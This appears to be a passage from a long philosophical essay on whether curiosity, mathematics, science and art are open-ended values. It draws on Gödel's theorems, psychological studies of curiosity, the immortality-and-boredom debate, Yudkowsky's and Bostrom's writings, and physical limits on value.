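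An open-ended interest may not require special training. Mill thought a tolerable education was enough and did not require the mind of a philosopher. Six of the 15 listeners in the four-week experiment had little or no formal training in music. Madison and Schiölde cite research in which people with more musical experience did not prefer more complex music, so training may change what a person can enjoy without making her want more music overall. The effects of training are also hard to separate from those of temperament, because children who dislike music lessons tend to give them up.

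The answer therefore depends on whether premise 2 is about desire or benefit. A man who has played the same forty records since he was 25 and wants no others has a satiable desire for music, but he might still benefit from a forty-first. The listeners who heard unfamiliar excerpts every day came to like them more. Their ratings rose most for the excerpts they had liked least at first, though very low first ratings tend to rise somewhat on a second measurement anyway.

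## Intellectual value: whether inquiry has an end

Inquiry depends on a supply of new things more than listening to music does, because a person can enjoy the same forty records for decades but hardly anyone wants to learn the same fact twice. The intellectual half of premise 2 is true only if there is always more to know and people would always care to know it. These conditions are separate, since people could lose interest in an endless subject or still be curious about a finished one.

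### What Gödel proved about mathematics

Mathematics is the best candidate for an endless subject, because logicians have a proof relevant to whether it can end. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel published two theorems about formal theories, which consist of axioms (statements accepted without proof) and exact rules for deriving further statements from them. A theory is consistent if nobody can derive both a statement and its negation from it.

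*Inexhaustibility* (Franzén, 2003) carefully explains what follows from Gödel's incompleteness theorems. Its introduction explains that the first theorem is that every consistent theory in a wide class contains at least one statement that nobody can prove or disprove from its axioms. Roughly, the class consists of theories that contain enough arithmetic and have axioms a computer could list. The second theorem is that the axioms of such a theory are not enough to prove it consistent.

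Gödel coded formulas and proofs as numbers, so that statements about proofs become statements about arithmetic. He then constructed a statement D that is true exactly when D has no proof from the axioms. If D had a proof from the axioms, the theory could verify that proof and so also prove that D is false. A consistent theory therefore cannot prove D, and so D is true.

Franzén emphasises a positive side of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem that Gödel himself pointed out. A mathematician who sees that certain axioms are correct can also see that they are consistent, since correct axioms cannot lead to a contradiction. But she cannot derive their consistency from the axioms themselves. Adding it as a new axiom therefore gives her a stronger theory, and she can then do the same with that theory. In *Godel ad infinitum* (2000), Franzén describes this as the source of the apparent inexhaustibility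 of mathematical knowledge, because we can extend any theory we recognise as sound to a stronger one that we also recognise as sound.

In *What Do Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?* (Wolchover, 2026), the logician Rachael Alvir points out that Gödel's statements are undecidable only relative to one theory, and that mathematicians can settle them in a larger one. She therefore disagrees with the common description of the first theorem as a limit on knowledge, which is based on the fact that it seems to imply that some questions have no answer. She doubts that there are any questions that no acceptable theory could settle. Premise 2 is more plausible if she is right, because mathematicians could want the answer to an unanswerable question but could never learn it.

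### Endless truths and interesting ones

The new axioms in Franzén's sequence are endless, but they are also rather alike. A mathematician who has added "this theory is consistent" a thousand times probably won't learn much from doing it again. (Continuing past infinitely many steps is harder and takes some ingenuity.)

We don't need Gödel's theorems to find infinitely many truths, because even a complete subject can contain them. In *The impact of the incompleteness theorems on mathematics* (2006), Feferman mentions a system of arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, which Moses Presburger showed to be complete in 1928. Its axioms settle every question that anyone can state in it, but it still contains 1 + 1 = 2, 1 + 2 = 3 and so on forever.

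Most truths are not worth anyone's time. The philosopher Ernest Sosa gave the example of counting the grains in a handful of sand from the beach. This would establish a new truth, and there are enough handfuls to occupy humanity for a very long time, but nobody would take this as evidence that intellectual values are open-ended.

Incompleteness has so far had little effect on the questions most mathematicians care about. Feferman reported in 2006 that nobody had shown any arithmetical conjecture of prior interest to be undecidable in the standard axioms of arithmetic or their extensions. In the closest case he described, Jeff Paris and Leo Harrington slightly modified a known theorem about colouring sets of numbers and showed in 1977 that the modified statement was true but unprovable from the standard axioms of arithmetic. Set theory has a better example, the continuum hypothesis, which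 is a claim about the sizes of infinite sets. Mathematicians had cared about it since the nineteenth century, and in 1963 Paul Cohen completed the proof that the standard axioms of set theory do not settle it.

Feferman thought a different kind of inexhaustibility mattered much more in practice. Mathematicians can derive infinitely many propositions from whatever axioms they use, and at any moment they have derived only finitely many. He thought progress mostly comes from using accepted principles ingeniously rather than from finding new ones. This better describes what the number theorist enjoys. It guarantees that she will never run out of theorems, but not that she will keep finding good ones. Her reason to expect good ones is empirical, since mathematicians have kept finding them for more than two thousand years.

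### Whether science could be finished

The physicist Freeman Dyson hoped that physics would be as inexhaustible as mathematics. In a passage that Stöltzner quotes, he wrote that he would be disappointed if a finite set of equations described the whole of physical reality. In 2004 he argued that Gödel had ruled this out, because the laws of physics include the rules of arithmetic and so must also be incomplete.

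Feferman replied in a letter to The New York Review of Books (2004) that the undecidable statements would belong to arithmetic, so the specifically physical laws could still be complete. Dyson accepted the correction and thanked him for explaining why we don't need Gödel's theorem to be convinced that science is inexhaustible.

In the same year, the computer scientist John McCarthy imagined physicists who live inside Conway's Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off (*Freeman Dyson on Inexhaustibility*, 2004). In Life, a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off comes on if exactly three are. Patterns in the grid can work as computers and copy themselves, so in principle it could contain physicists. They could work out the rule, or at least guess it, and their fundamental physics would then be complete. Their mathematics could still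 be the same as ours, and just as inexhaustible.

Stephen Hawking once expected physicists to find a final theory soon, but he changed his mind. In his 2002 lecture *Gödel and the end of physics*, he argued that physicists and their models are part of the universe they describe. A model has to store its information in particles, which have energy, and too much energy in one place collapses into a black hole. He concluded that nobody could predict the future to arbitrary accuracy, and suggested by analogy with Gödel's theorem that even an improved theory would be incomplete. He was glad of this, because he thought people would stagnate without new discoveries.

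McCarthy's physicists couldn't predict their whole universe either, since a detailed model of every cell would need at least as many cells as the grid itself. But they could still know the rule that governs the grid. Hawking gives good reasons to think that prediction has limits, but they don't show that the laws can't be written down in a finite list. Zach, a philosopher who reviewed a later book by Franzén, agrees that Dyson and Hawking apply Gödel too quickly. He adds that the theorems could still be useful here once someone specifies precisely what a "complete" physical theory would have to prove.

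Even if physicists did find the final laws, most of science would remain. Brian Greene, whose book had prompted Dyson's argument, wrote in the same exchange of letters that the search for the basic constituents and laws of the universe may one day end. But he regarded this search as one limited chapter of inquiry, and described the work of understanding complicated things as "likely endless". Similarly, a beginner at chess can learn all the rules in an afternoon and then study the game for the rest of her life.

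Individual subjects do end, however. Explorers have found all the continents, and anatomists have named all the bones in the human body. So inquiry as a whole continues only if new subjects keep replacing the finished ones.

The physicist David Deutsch argued in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that inquiry has no end. He holds that people create knowledge by guessing at explanations and criticising the guesses, and that this method can explain anything in nature. If some part of the world were inexplicable, he argues, it could affect the other parts, and we could not really explain those either. He concludes that believing in such a limit is no better than believing in the supernatural. He also thinks that every solution brings new problems, because even our best explanations contain errors and gaps.

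The first half of this argument, if it works, shows that people can solve any problem they meet. It does not follow that they will always meet new ones, since McCarthy's physicists could solve every fundamental problem they had and then have none left. The second half is meant to show that new problems will always arise, but it seems to rely on the fact that we can never be certain a theory is free of errors. People could have a correct theory without being certain of it, and they might test it for a million years without finding an error.

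### Questions that lead to questions

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued more directly that "every question that is answered gives rise to yet further questions", which he called Kant's principle of question propagation (quoted in First Things' *What Science Cannot Know*). One reason to believe it is that people need concepts before they can ask questions. The ancient Romans could not have wondered how computers would change society, because they had no concept of a computer.

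Questions can also disappear without an answer. Chemists stopped asking how much phlogiston a log contains when they stopped believing in phlogiston, the substance that burning materials supposedly released. Whether inquiry ends therefore depends on how many new questions each settled question raises on average, whether it was answered or dropped. Suppose that scientists begin with 100 questions and that each one they settle raises 0.9 new ones. They will settle 100/(1 − 0.9) = 1,000 questions in all and then finish. If each raises one or more, they will never finish.

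Even then, the new questions may be less interesting. Suppose the first question has an interest of 1, and every answer raises two further questions, each 40% as interesting as the question that led to it. The second generation of questions has a total interest of 0.8, and the third 0.64. The number of questions grows without limit, but their combined interest never exceeds 5. If each new question were at least half as interesting as its parent, the combined interest would also grow without limit. We therefore cannot infer from Rescher's principle whether the value of inquiry is bounded, because the principle does not specify how interesting the later questions are.

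He did propose a rule for how much people gain from additional information. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nicholas Rescher*, he held that knowledge grows as the logarithm of the available information. Someone who goes from a thousand items of information to a million would then double her knowledge, and would need a trillion items to double it again. Knowledge would then have no ceiling. The rule is a rough generalisation, though, and its accuracy depends on how one counts items of knowledge. (If gathering information also becomes more expensive, each step in knowledge will cost even more.)

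### Curiosity as a gap

The supply of questions is of little use to someone who doesn't care about the answers. In his influential paper *The Psychology of Curiosity* (1994), George Loewenstein argued that people become curious when they notice a gap between what they know and what they want to know. On his account, the gap feels unpleasant, rather like hunger, until they get the missing information. He also thought the answer often disappoints them.

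On this theory, each question is as satiable as a need can be. Someone who wonders which actor she has just seen in a film wants one name, and once she has it, hearing it again is worth nothing to her.

Loewenstein also thought that learning can make people more curious. Someone who knows the capitals of 3 of the 50 American states probably thinks of herself as knowing three capitals, while someone who knows 47 is more likely to think about the three she is missing and want to look them up. This complicates Maslow's idea that the wish to understand grows as people satisfy it, because curiosity can grow even when people have nearly reached the end of a subject. The person who knows 47 capitals is more curious than the beginner, but her curiosity will be gone after three more answers.

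Experiments support parts of this account. In *The Wick in the Candle of Learning* (2009), Min Jeong Kang, Colin Camerer and colleagues showed 40 trivia questions to 19 students. The students were most curious when they were moderately confident of their answer, and less curious when they had no idea or were almost sure. In a further experiment, people were more willing to spend scarce tokens or waiting time to see the answers they were more curious about.

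Curiosity also helps people remember. Matthias Gruber, Bernard Gelman and Charan Ranganath (2014) had volunteers rate their curiosity about trivia questions, then wait several seconds for each answer while a picture of a face appeared. In a surprise test soon afterwards, people recalled about 71% of the answers they had been very curious about and 54% of the others. They were also slightly better at recognising faces they had seen while very curious (42% compared with 38%), although the faces had nothing to do with the questions.

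The results with faces suggest one way that curiosity about a single question could lead to wider learning. But the researchers in both studies used trivia questions, which have short, final answers, and did not check whether the answers led people to ask anything else. Learning an actor's name usually raises no further questions, while learning why the sky is blue may lead someone to ask why sunsets are red. Experiments on trivia are therefore good evidence that curiosity about individual questions is satiable, but very weak evidence about curiosity in general.

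### Interest as progress in compression

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber developed a theory in which particular things become boring but the drive to learn does not. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, argues that data is interesting to an observer while she is learning to predict or compress it better. To compress data is to describe it in fewer bits (zeros and ones) by using its regularities. Her reward for learning is the number of bits she saves:

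reward = bits needed before learning − bits needed after learning.

Suppose an observer records whether a machine is running on each of 1,000 days, using one bit a day. She notices that it always stops for the last three days of every ten. She can leave those 300 days out of her record, so she needs only 700 bits (plus a few for the rule, which we can ignore). Her reward is the number of bits saved, 300. When she looks at the same record the next day, she still needs 700 bits, so her reward is zero. If she later finds another regularity that lets her describe the record in 650 bits, she gets a reward of 50, and then zero again.

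However clever she is, her rewards from this record can't add up to more than 1,000, because that was its original length. If the machine runs at random on the remaining 700 days, she will get nothing after the first 300. The theory explains why people are bored both by things they have fully understood, which they have already compressed as far as they can, and by noise, which they can't compress at all.

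It also explains how people can tire of a style even when each piece is new to them. If the observer starts recording a second machine that follows the same timetable, she uses the rule from the beginning, needs only 700 bits, and learns nothing from the new record.

Schmidhuber distinguishes this kind of interest from beauty, which he equates with how few bits the observer needs to encode something. Once she learns the rule, she finds the record more beautiful but no longer interesting. In an earlier paper, *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007), he wrote that known beauty is boring unless it brings some other reward, and that an unusually large breakthrough in compression deserves to be called a discovery.

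The drive can continue as long as the observer keeps encountering regularities that she can learn but does not yet know. This may depend on her having limited computing power, like the observers in Schmidhuber's theory, who find regularities gradually. An observer with unlimited computing power could immediately find the shortest description of any data. If her whole universe followed one short rule, as in Conway's Life, she might get one enormous reward and no further rewards after it.

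The theory has an obvious weakness as an account of what people value, because it counts bits regardless of what they describe. Saving 300 bits on a bus timetable earns the same reward as saving 300 bits on the causes of a disease. Most people would care more about the disease, and not only because a cure would be useful. Schmidhuber also presents the theory as a postulate about how intelligent agents work or should work, so it does not by itself show how long human curiosity lasts.

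Schmidhuber and Loewenstein would disagree about what finishing inquiry would be like. For Loewenstein, curiosity is an unpleasant gap in what we know, so a person who knew everything she wanted to know would be like someone who has had enough to eat. She would have lost something good if, as Schmidhuber thinks, curiosity is pleasure in making progress. Hawking's relief that the search will never end makes sense only on Schmidhuber's view. Ordinary experience partly supports both views. People look up a forgotten name to be rid of the question, but people who like crosswords want to solve them themselves.

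### Understanding something and discovering it first

Being first to make a discovery is a positional good, as the quarrel between Newton and Leibniz over calculus illustrated, but working out a theorem for oneself is not. A student who proves Pythagoras's theorem without help makes a real discovery, even though others proved it thousands of years ago. If every interesting truth were already in a library, nobody could be the first to discover one, but every child would still be born knowing none of them and could not come close to learning them all in an ordinary lifetime.

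For people who think that knowledge is good in itself, it matters whether the good lies in humanity's discovering a truth or in each person's understanding it. Humanity can discover each truth only once, but every person who learns it gains understanding. If the good lies in understanding, the total therefore grows with the number of people who learn, even if there are no new truths left to find.

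A recent release of mathematics by OpenAI shows how discovery can occur without understanding. On 6 October 2026, the company published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. It said an unreleased AI model had written them after researchers gave it about 4,000 problems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that mathematicians have not confirmed the major claims and that the advisory group OpenAI consulted has not endorsed them. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day after someone found a sign error, and that about 42% of the main results have a version that a computer can check. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating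 claims that a single agent solved a problem in one attempt as unverified until others can replicate them.

If many of these proofs turn out to be correct and new, people have lost the chance to find them first, but they can still work to understand them. A computer can confirm that each step of a proof follows from the last without anyone learning why the theorem is true. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI plans to fund workshops on understanding the major results. Even at the extremely fast pace of one group of results a week, a mathematician would need just over seven years to understand this one release.

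## Whether novelty would run out

A mathematician with an ordinary lifespan will die long before she runs out of mathematics, so her life is a weak test of whether her interest is open-ended. Living for thousands of years would be a harder test, as would belonging to a civilisation of trillions of people who had tried nearly everything between them. Philosophers have mostly approached these cases by asking whether an immortal person would get bored.

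### Williams's argument that endless life would be tedious

Bernard Williams took the title of his essay *The Makropulos Case* (1973) from a play by Karel Čapek. In the play, a court physician in the sixteenth century tries out an elixir of life on his daughter, Elina Makropulos. Three hundred years later she is still physically in her prime, but everything has become joyless to her, and singing and silence seem the same. She refuses another dose and dies. (Williams wrote that she had been 42 for three hundred years. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014), in *Immortality and Boredom*, put her at 37 and observe that Williams was 42 when he gave the lecture behind the essay.)

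Williams thought that anyone in her position would end up the same way. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person has a reason to go on living only while she has categorical desires, which are desires that do not presuppose that she will be alive anyway. The wish to finish a novel can be one. The wish for pain relief is not, since someone who hopes to die tomorrow may still want it today.
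2. A possible future gives her a reason to want it only if she will be the one living it and if it suits what she cares about now. Her character therefore has to stay much the same.
3. Someone with a fixed character can find only certain sorts of things worth doing, and in an endless life she will eventually have done them all.
4. She will then have no categorical desires left, and so no reason to go on.

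The obvious way out is for her to change and acquire new interests, which premise 2 is meant to block. *Immortal Curiosity* points out that if being the same person means having the same body, she could replace all her categorical desires and still be herself. But Williams's argument did not depend only on identity. He also thought she would have no reason now to want a future full of interests foreign to her.

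This seems too strict. Most of what a woman of 60 cares about would have meant little to her at 10, yet at 10 she had good reason to want to reach 60. If gradual change is acceptable over fifty years, it is hard to see why it would be unacceptable over five thousand, as long as each stage of her life grows out of the one before.

In premise 3, Williams claims that everything a person values is satiable, given enough time. Mill held the opposite view, that a cultivated mind has inexhaustible sources of interest. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin think three hundred years is far too short for Williams's claim to be plausible. They quote the philosopher Connie Rosati, who observes that some people are curious about almost everything and others are happy with very little. A long life might therefore be unbearable only for people who have narrow interests and also bore easily.

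### Pleasures that bear repeating

John Martin Fischer argued in *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994) that Williams had overlooked repeatable pleasures, such as a good meal, a concert or sex, which lose their appeal for a while and then regain it. Fischer distinguished these from self-exhausting pleasures, which people have no wish to repeat, such as climbing a mountain to prove to themselves that they can. He thought that people who spaced repeatable pleasures sensibly could enjoy them forever. His emphasis on spacing fits the experiments in which people tired of a song played twenty times in a row but not of a weekly dinner.

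Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin quote Corliss Lamont, who wrote that he had been drinking water for sixty-two years and still loved it. Water is a poor example, because thirst returns whenever the body loses water. Hardly anyone stays alive to quench thirst, so it is a conditional desire by Williams's definition. Music is a better example, since a person might well want to live until next summer to attend a music festival.

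Fischer claimed only that a life with good meals and beautiful music every week would be better than no life, which seems right. He never claimed that people care only about repeatable pleasures. But his reply supports immortality and does not show that novelty would last. Someone who listens to the same quartet once a year for ten thousand years has a lasting but not open-ended interest, because she never needs a new piece. Her demand for resources recurs but doesn't grow, like the demand for bread.

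Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin also argue that novelty need not run out. People keep writing books, so an immortal reader would always have more to read. If a thousand novels worth reading appear each year and she reads a hundred, she falls another nine hundred behind. New diseases also keep appearing, so medical researchers would not run out of work either. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin suggest that people who expect inevitable boredom are picturing human projects as a library with a large but fixed number of books.

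The philosopher Shelly Kagan accepts that after a million years there would still be unsolved problems and unseen paintings, but he doesn't think they would be new in a way that could still engage someone who had seen billions of others. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin reply that he seems to treat a painting as a source of information, when the experience of looking at it may be valuable in itself. They add that it would be bizarre for someone to say she had had many friends and had got everything there is to get out of friendship.

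The reply works well for friendship but less well for mathematics, where much of the pleasure lies in insight. A person cannot have the same insight twice, and if proving new theorems eventually takes only variations on old insights, Kagan could be right about mathematics but wrong about friendship. Neither side has much evidence, because both are extrapolating from lives of about 80 years to lives thousands of times longer. *Immortality and Meaning* (2009) concludes that neither Williams nor his critics have firm grounds for their claims.

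### Whether the boredom would be permanent

Even if an immortal person did get bored, she might recover. Bortolotti and Nagasawa (2009), in *Immortality without boredom*, distinguish situational boredom, a reaction to particular circumstances, from habitual boredom, which follows a person from one activity to the next. Hearing the same lecture every day would cause situational boredom, and leaving the room would cure it. Elina Makropulos has habitual boredom. Williams needs to show that enough repetition would turn situational boredom into habitual boredom, and Bortolotti and Nagasawa conclude that he gives no persuasive argument for this.

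They are right that people who suffer from chronic boredom today did not become bored by doing everything. But the distinction does not entirely remove the worry. If someone really had run out of worthwhile things to do, everything she could still do would be like the lecture. Her boredom would be permanent even though it was a reaction to her circumstances.

A. G. Gorman defends a weaker version of Williams's conclusion, on which people with certain unusual psychological features might enjoy living forever, but nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. This warning is much more serious for someone who could never choose to stop living. Someone who could stop, as Makropulos could by no longer taking the elixir, only has to predict whether the next few centuries are likely to be worth having, not how she will feel in a million years.

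An immortal person might also have plenty of things to do and never get round to them. The philosopher Todd May writes that without death there would always be time to try something later, and less would be at stake in our choices. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin answer that this applies only to people who cannot die. A person who never aged or fell ill could still die in an accident. They cite an estimate by the longevity researcher Steven Austad that such people would live for 5,775 years on average before a fatal accident. If the risk were the same every year, about one in 33 million of them would reach the age of 100,000. So unless people also find a way to survive accidents, the practical question is whether novelty can last for several thousand years, which is much easier than lasting forever.

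The debate continues in Cave and Fischer's *Should You Choose to Live Forever*, where Stephen Cave argues that would-be immortals face several dilemmas, including boredom and overpopulation, while Fischer argues that much longer lives could be desirable and recognisably human.

### How many melodies there are

Williams wrote that all the "sorts of things" that could make sense to Makropulos had already happened to her. Whether novelty would run out depends on how finely we divide experiences into sorts, and counting melodies shows how much.

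If each note can be any of 12 pitches, there are 12^100, or about 8 × 10^107, possible melodies of 100 equal-length notes. Someone who listened to 50-second melodies for two hours a day would hear 144 a day, or about 53,000 a year.

Most of these melodies would sound like random notes to her, and a huge number would sound alike. If she notices only whether each note is higher than, lower than, or the same as the last one, she can tell 3^99 melodies apart. A stricter assumption is that she hears each melody as ten phrases and recognises only 50 kinds of phrase, which leaves 50^10 melodies. Suppose also that only one in a billion of those is worth hearing.

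| What counts as another melody | How many | Time to hear them all |
|---|---|---|
| Any different sequence of notes | 8 × 10^107 | 10^103 years |
| A different pattern of rises and falls | 2 × 10^47 | 3 × 10^42 years |
| A different series of ten phrases | 10^17 | 2 trillion years |
| A different series of phrases, and worth hearing | 98 million | 1,860 years |

The assumptions in the last two rows are invented, and other choices would give very different answers, which makes it difficult to argue from the number of possible works. No one could use up the number in the first row, but Austad's unageing person would use up the number in the last row well within their expected 5,775 years. As a young man, Mill worried that composers would use up the beautiful combinations of notes. He underestimated the number of combinations, but he was right to ask what proportion of them were beautiful.

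Longer melodies change the answer again. Imagine a listener who can follow 20 phrases as easily as the first listener followed ten, and suppose that a 20-phrase melody is worth hearing only if both halves would be worth hearing separately. She has 98 million choices for each half, or about 10^16 melodies altogether. At 100 seconds each, they would last her 360 billion years. So doubling how much she can take in at once multiplies her supply of music by nearly two hundred million. (This treats any two good halves as making a good and different whole, which is generous.)

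### Minds that grow

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about advanced AI, relied on a similar effect in *Fun Theory*, a series of essays he finished in 2009. He wanted to know whether a future without poverty, disease or death would leave people anything worth doing.

In the essay *Complex Novelty*, Yudkowsky discusses Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*. Peer is a software copy of a human being and can rewrite his own motives. He has made himself love carving table legs, and has finished 162,329 of them. Peer is completely content, but Yudkowsky thinks something is badly wrong with this as a picture of the good life. The next table leg is new only in the sense that the number 162,330 is new. Novelty worth having should teach a person something she could not have worked out from what she had already done.

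By this standard, learning uses up novelty. A person who generalises quickly sees that many apparently different challenges are really the same, much as Schmidhuber's observer gains nothing from a second machine that follows a familiar timetable. A clever person might therefore run out of novelty sooner than a slow one. Yudkowsky replies that greater intelligence also opens up challenges previously out of reach. Humans can enjoy far more kinds of things than chimpanzees can, and he thinks this difference is much greater than the difference in brain size. If minds can keep growing, he expects new kinds of challenges to become available faster than those minds could work through them.

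The comparison with chimpanzees is suggestive, but it covers a single step and does not show that the next step up, or the hundredth, would bring a similar gain. Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) has nothing further to offer however intelligent the player becomes, and nobody knows how much of the world is like that. Premise 2 of Williams's argument is also a problem for the proposal, since a mind a thousand times more capable than a human one might care about nothing that the human it grew from cared about. Someone who thinks growing up is good for a child will probably not mind this, as long as the growth is gradual.

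Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) argues against preventing boredom by removing people's capacity for it. He thinks that boredom is a complicated part of what people value. People want to get bored with replaying the same level of a video game, even if the colour of its pixels changes, but they do not want to get bored with breathing. An agent without this value might look for the best experience it could find and then repeat it forever, trying alternatives only when they seemed likely to be better. Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) uses the loss of boredom as an example of how a future that respected all but one human value could be almost worthless.

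Someone who believes that only pleasure matters would deny that repeating an experience makes it worthless, provided it is pleasant enough. For her, boredom is bad because it is unpleasant, so removing it is an improvement. Yudkowsky's argument is aimed at people who feel that something is missing from Peer's life, even though Peer doesn't feel that himself.

### Interest for a person and interest in itself

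Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* centres on a related distinction, between whether something interests a person and whether it is worth her interest. In the world he imagines, technology can alter people's brains as easily as their surroundings, so nobody has to feel bored. *Book Review*, an essay about the book on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that people there could always fall back on wireheading, which means producing bliss by acting directly on the brain. The remaining worry is that they would be fascinated by things that do not deserve it, which technology cannot rule out.

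Bostrom is unsure whether someone who lived for a billion years would exhaust the possibilities of art. AI systems could produce new works faster than she could get through them, but the worthwhile possibilities might still be limited. He also notes that novelty declines even in an ordinary life. He jokes that his lectures will probably interest his audience less than the toy xylophone they each received at the age of one, which added a lot to the little they had experienced. Adults gain less in proportion, but he suggests that their higher level of thinking may make up for this.

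How interesting a very long life would be depends on how we measure interest, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that a person learns at a steady rate, and that each year's interest is the proportion by which it adds to what she already knows. Her total interest then grows as the logarithm of her age. The years from 1 to 80 contain as much interest as the years from 80 to 6,400, or from 6,400 to 512,000. The interest in each year becomes very small but never reaches zero. If interest depends instead on how advanced her thinking is, the later years could easily be the best ones.

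Bostrom asks the same question about very large populations. A first reading of *Hamlet* is new to each reader, but it adds nothing new to a world in which millions have already read the play. Suppose there are N kinds of interesting life and each of P people lives one of them at random. When N is large, the share of kinds that somebody has lived is about 1 − e^(−P/N). This is the bounded but never full curve, which approaches 100% without reaching it. With a trillion kinds, a trillion people would cover 63% of them and five trillion would cover 99.3%. After that, almost every additional life repeats one that somebody else has lived. A larger population therefore soon adds almost nothing if what matters is the variety in the world, but the repetition takes nothing away if what matters is how interesting each life is to the person living it.

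Bostrom suggests that if people ran out of art, they could change their standards slightly and learn to care about finer distinctions. Sometimes this would be a real solution. A listener who learns to hear the difference between two violins has discovered a real difference, and her new interest responds to it. But people could also train themselves to be thrilled by slightly different shades of grey, and Yudkowsky's example of the recoloured video game is meant to make this look like cheating. Changing what a person finds interesting guarantees that she will be interested, but it doesn't make the things more worthy of her interest. Someone could reply that being worthy of interest just means interesting her, but then they would have no reason to object to Peer's table legs.

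Bostrom also suggests that some pleasures may not depend on being interesting. A person's 162,330th cup of tea, on her 200th birthday, may be as good as the one she had a century earlier. The tea is an example of Fischer's repeatable pleasures. Bostrom compares a life that has stopped developing to a kaleidoscope, in which fixed rules produce patterns that keep changing within limits.

*Book Review* is sceptical about some of the other things he counts on, such as sport. If scientists could predict from people's genes and training exactly how much each of them would be able to lift, few would find weightlifting exciting. Complete knowledge would then remove the novelty even from an activity that isn't meant to produce knowledge. The reviewer wonders whether people might prefer to forget, for example by living as Napoleon for a century with little or no memory of who they were before. Forgetting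 would restore novelty for a person as often as she liked, but her second century as Napoleon would add no variety to the world. Forgetting would also give up much of what made a long life attractive, because someone who keeps starting again can't build on what she did before.

### A ceiling set by physics

All this assumes that there will be enough time and matter for novelty to run out. In *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, Sandberg and Manheim (2021) argue that physics limits both, and therefore limits value of every kind. Because the universe's expansion is accelerating, nothing that leaves Earth can ever reach places now more than about 14.5 billion light-years away. The matter within that distance is finite and will eventually decay into a state that cannot support life or computation. Any region can also store only a limited amount of information, for the reason Hawking gave about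 black holes. They put this limit at 2.5 × 10^106 bits for the Milky Way and 8.3 × 10^121 bits for the reachable universe.

It follows that the part of the universe people can affect has only finitely many possible states. Someone who ranked them all from worst to best would have a finite list, and the best state would be a finite number of steps above the worst. Some people will object that certain things are infinitely better than others, as if no amount of food could make up for the loss of poetry. Sandberg and Manheim reply that in a finite universe ordinary numbers can express such a preference. If there is room for at most 1,000 meals, we can count a meal as 1 and a poem as 1,001, and one poem then outranks all the meals there could ever be. (For three ranked goods, of which there can be at most M each, they give the best a weight of M² + 1 and the next M + 1. That is slightly too little,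 because M units of the second good would come to M² + M. A weight of (M + 1)² works.)

They also argue that economic growth cannot continue at anything like its present rate. Growth of 2% a year for 100,000 years would multiply the world's output by 10^860. They imagine turning all the mass in the Milky Way into 4 × 10^40 people, each producing 10^100 dollars' worth of value a year. Reaching even that output over the same period would require annual growth of only about 0.3%. Over longer periods, the volume that people could reach grows at most with the cube of time, which any steady percentage growth eventually exceeds.

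The same arithmetic is a problem for Yudkowsky's growing minds, as he recognized. He wrote that if minds need exponentially more resources to keep their lives worthwhile, they will last only for millennia, even with whole galaxies to draw on. A 1.5-kilogram brain that doubled in mass every century would weigh as much as the Milky Way after about 14,000 years. But minds may not need to grow that fast. Each extra bit of memory doubles the number of states a mind can be in, so a modest increase in size could provide an enormous increase in variety, like the extra phrases in the melodies.

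Physicists may be wrong about some of this. Sandberg and Manheim point out that revolutions in physics have more often tightened limits than removed them. They accept, however, that for someone who multiplies values by probabilities, any chance of infinite value makes the total infinite. They suggest ignoring probabilities so tiny that no possible evidence could overcome them. This rule excludes a chance of one in 10^(10^123), but a reasonable person might think there is a one in a hundred chance that present-day cosmology is wrong about the universe's long-term future.

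Even if Sandberg and Manheim are right, their limit applies to all values equally, so it does not help distinguish aesthetic values from ordinary needs such as food. A hedonistic utilitarian with linear values would use every galaxy in a finite universe and still have a use for another, whereas someone who has had enough water would leave most of the galaxies alone. Sandberg and Manheim show that R, the amount of resources, has a maximum, but whether a value is satiable depends on what happens to it as R increases towards that maximum.

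Their limit also does not imply that people will run out of art. The Milky Way could not store a list of all 100-note melodies, even at one bit per melody. The reachable universe could store that list, but not a list of all 113-note melodies. By the most generous count, then, the universe will end before people run out of melodies, but by the strictest count in the table, melodies would last less than two thousand years. The right way to count depends on which differences between melodies listeners can hear and care about, not on the size of the universe.

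An interest is open-ended for a person if she will not run out of worthwhile new objects in her lifetime. This definition is more useful than one that requires new objects to keep coming forever, which no human interest could satisfy in a universe like this. Geography as the search for new continents was never open-ended, even for people with ordinary lifespans. Music is open-ended for anyone alive today, but it might not be for a listener who lived ten thousand years and never learned to hear anything more in it.

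## Whether open-ended interests need ever more resources

A listener who never runs out of new music may still need only a pair of headphones and a few free hours a week. Premise 3 of the four-step argument is that a value that does not satiate requires ever more resources. Whether that is true depends on how much each new object of interest requires and how many a person has time for.

### What one person has time for

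Someone who reads 80 books a year for 62 years gets through about 5,000. At $20 a book, her reading costs $1,600 a year, or much less if she uses a library. A thousand times the income would not let her read five million books. She could free up time by paying other people to cook and clean, or by giving up her job. If this took her from two hours of reading a day to eight, she might finish 20,000 books. After that, she could spend more on nicer editions and a better armchair, but she would have no more time to read.

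Books and films also get cheaper per person as their audience grows. Economists call such goods nonrival, meaning that one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. A film that costs $200 million to make costs $4 per viewer if 50 million people watch it and 40 cents if 500 million do, and an extra digital copy costs almost nothing. A larger population can therefore have more films without spending more per person. Bread is different, because ten times as many people need ten times as much flour.

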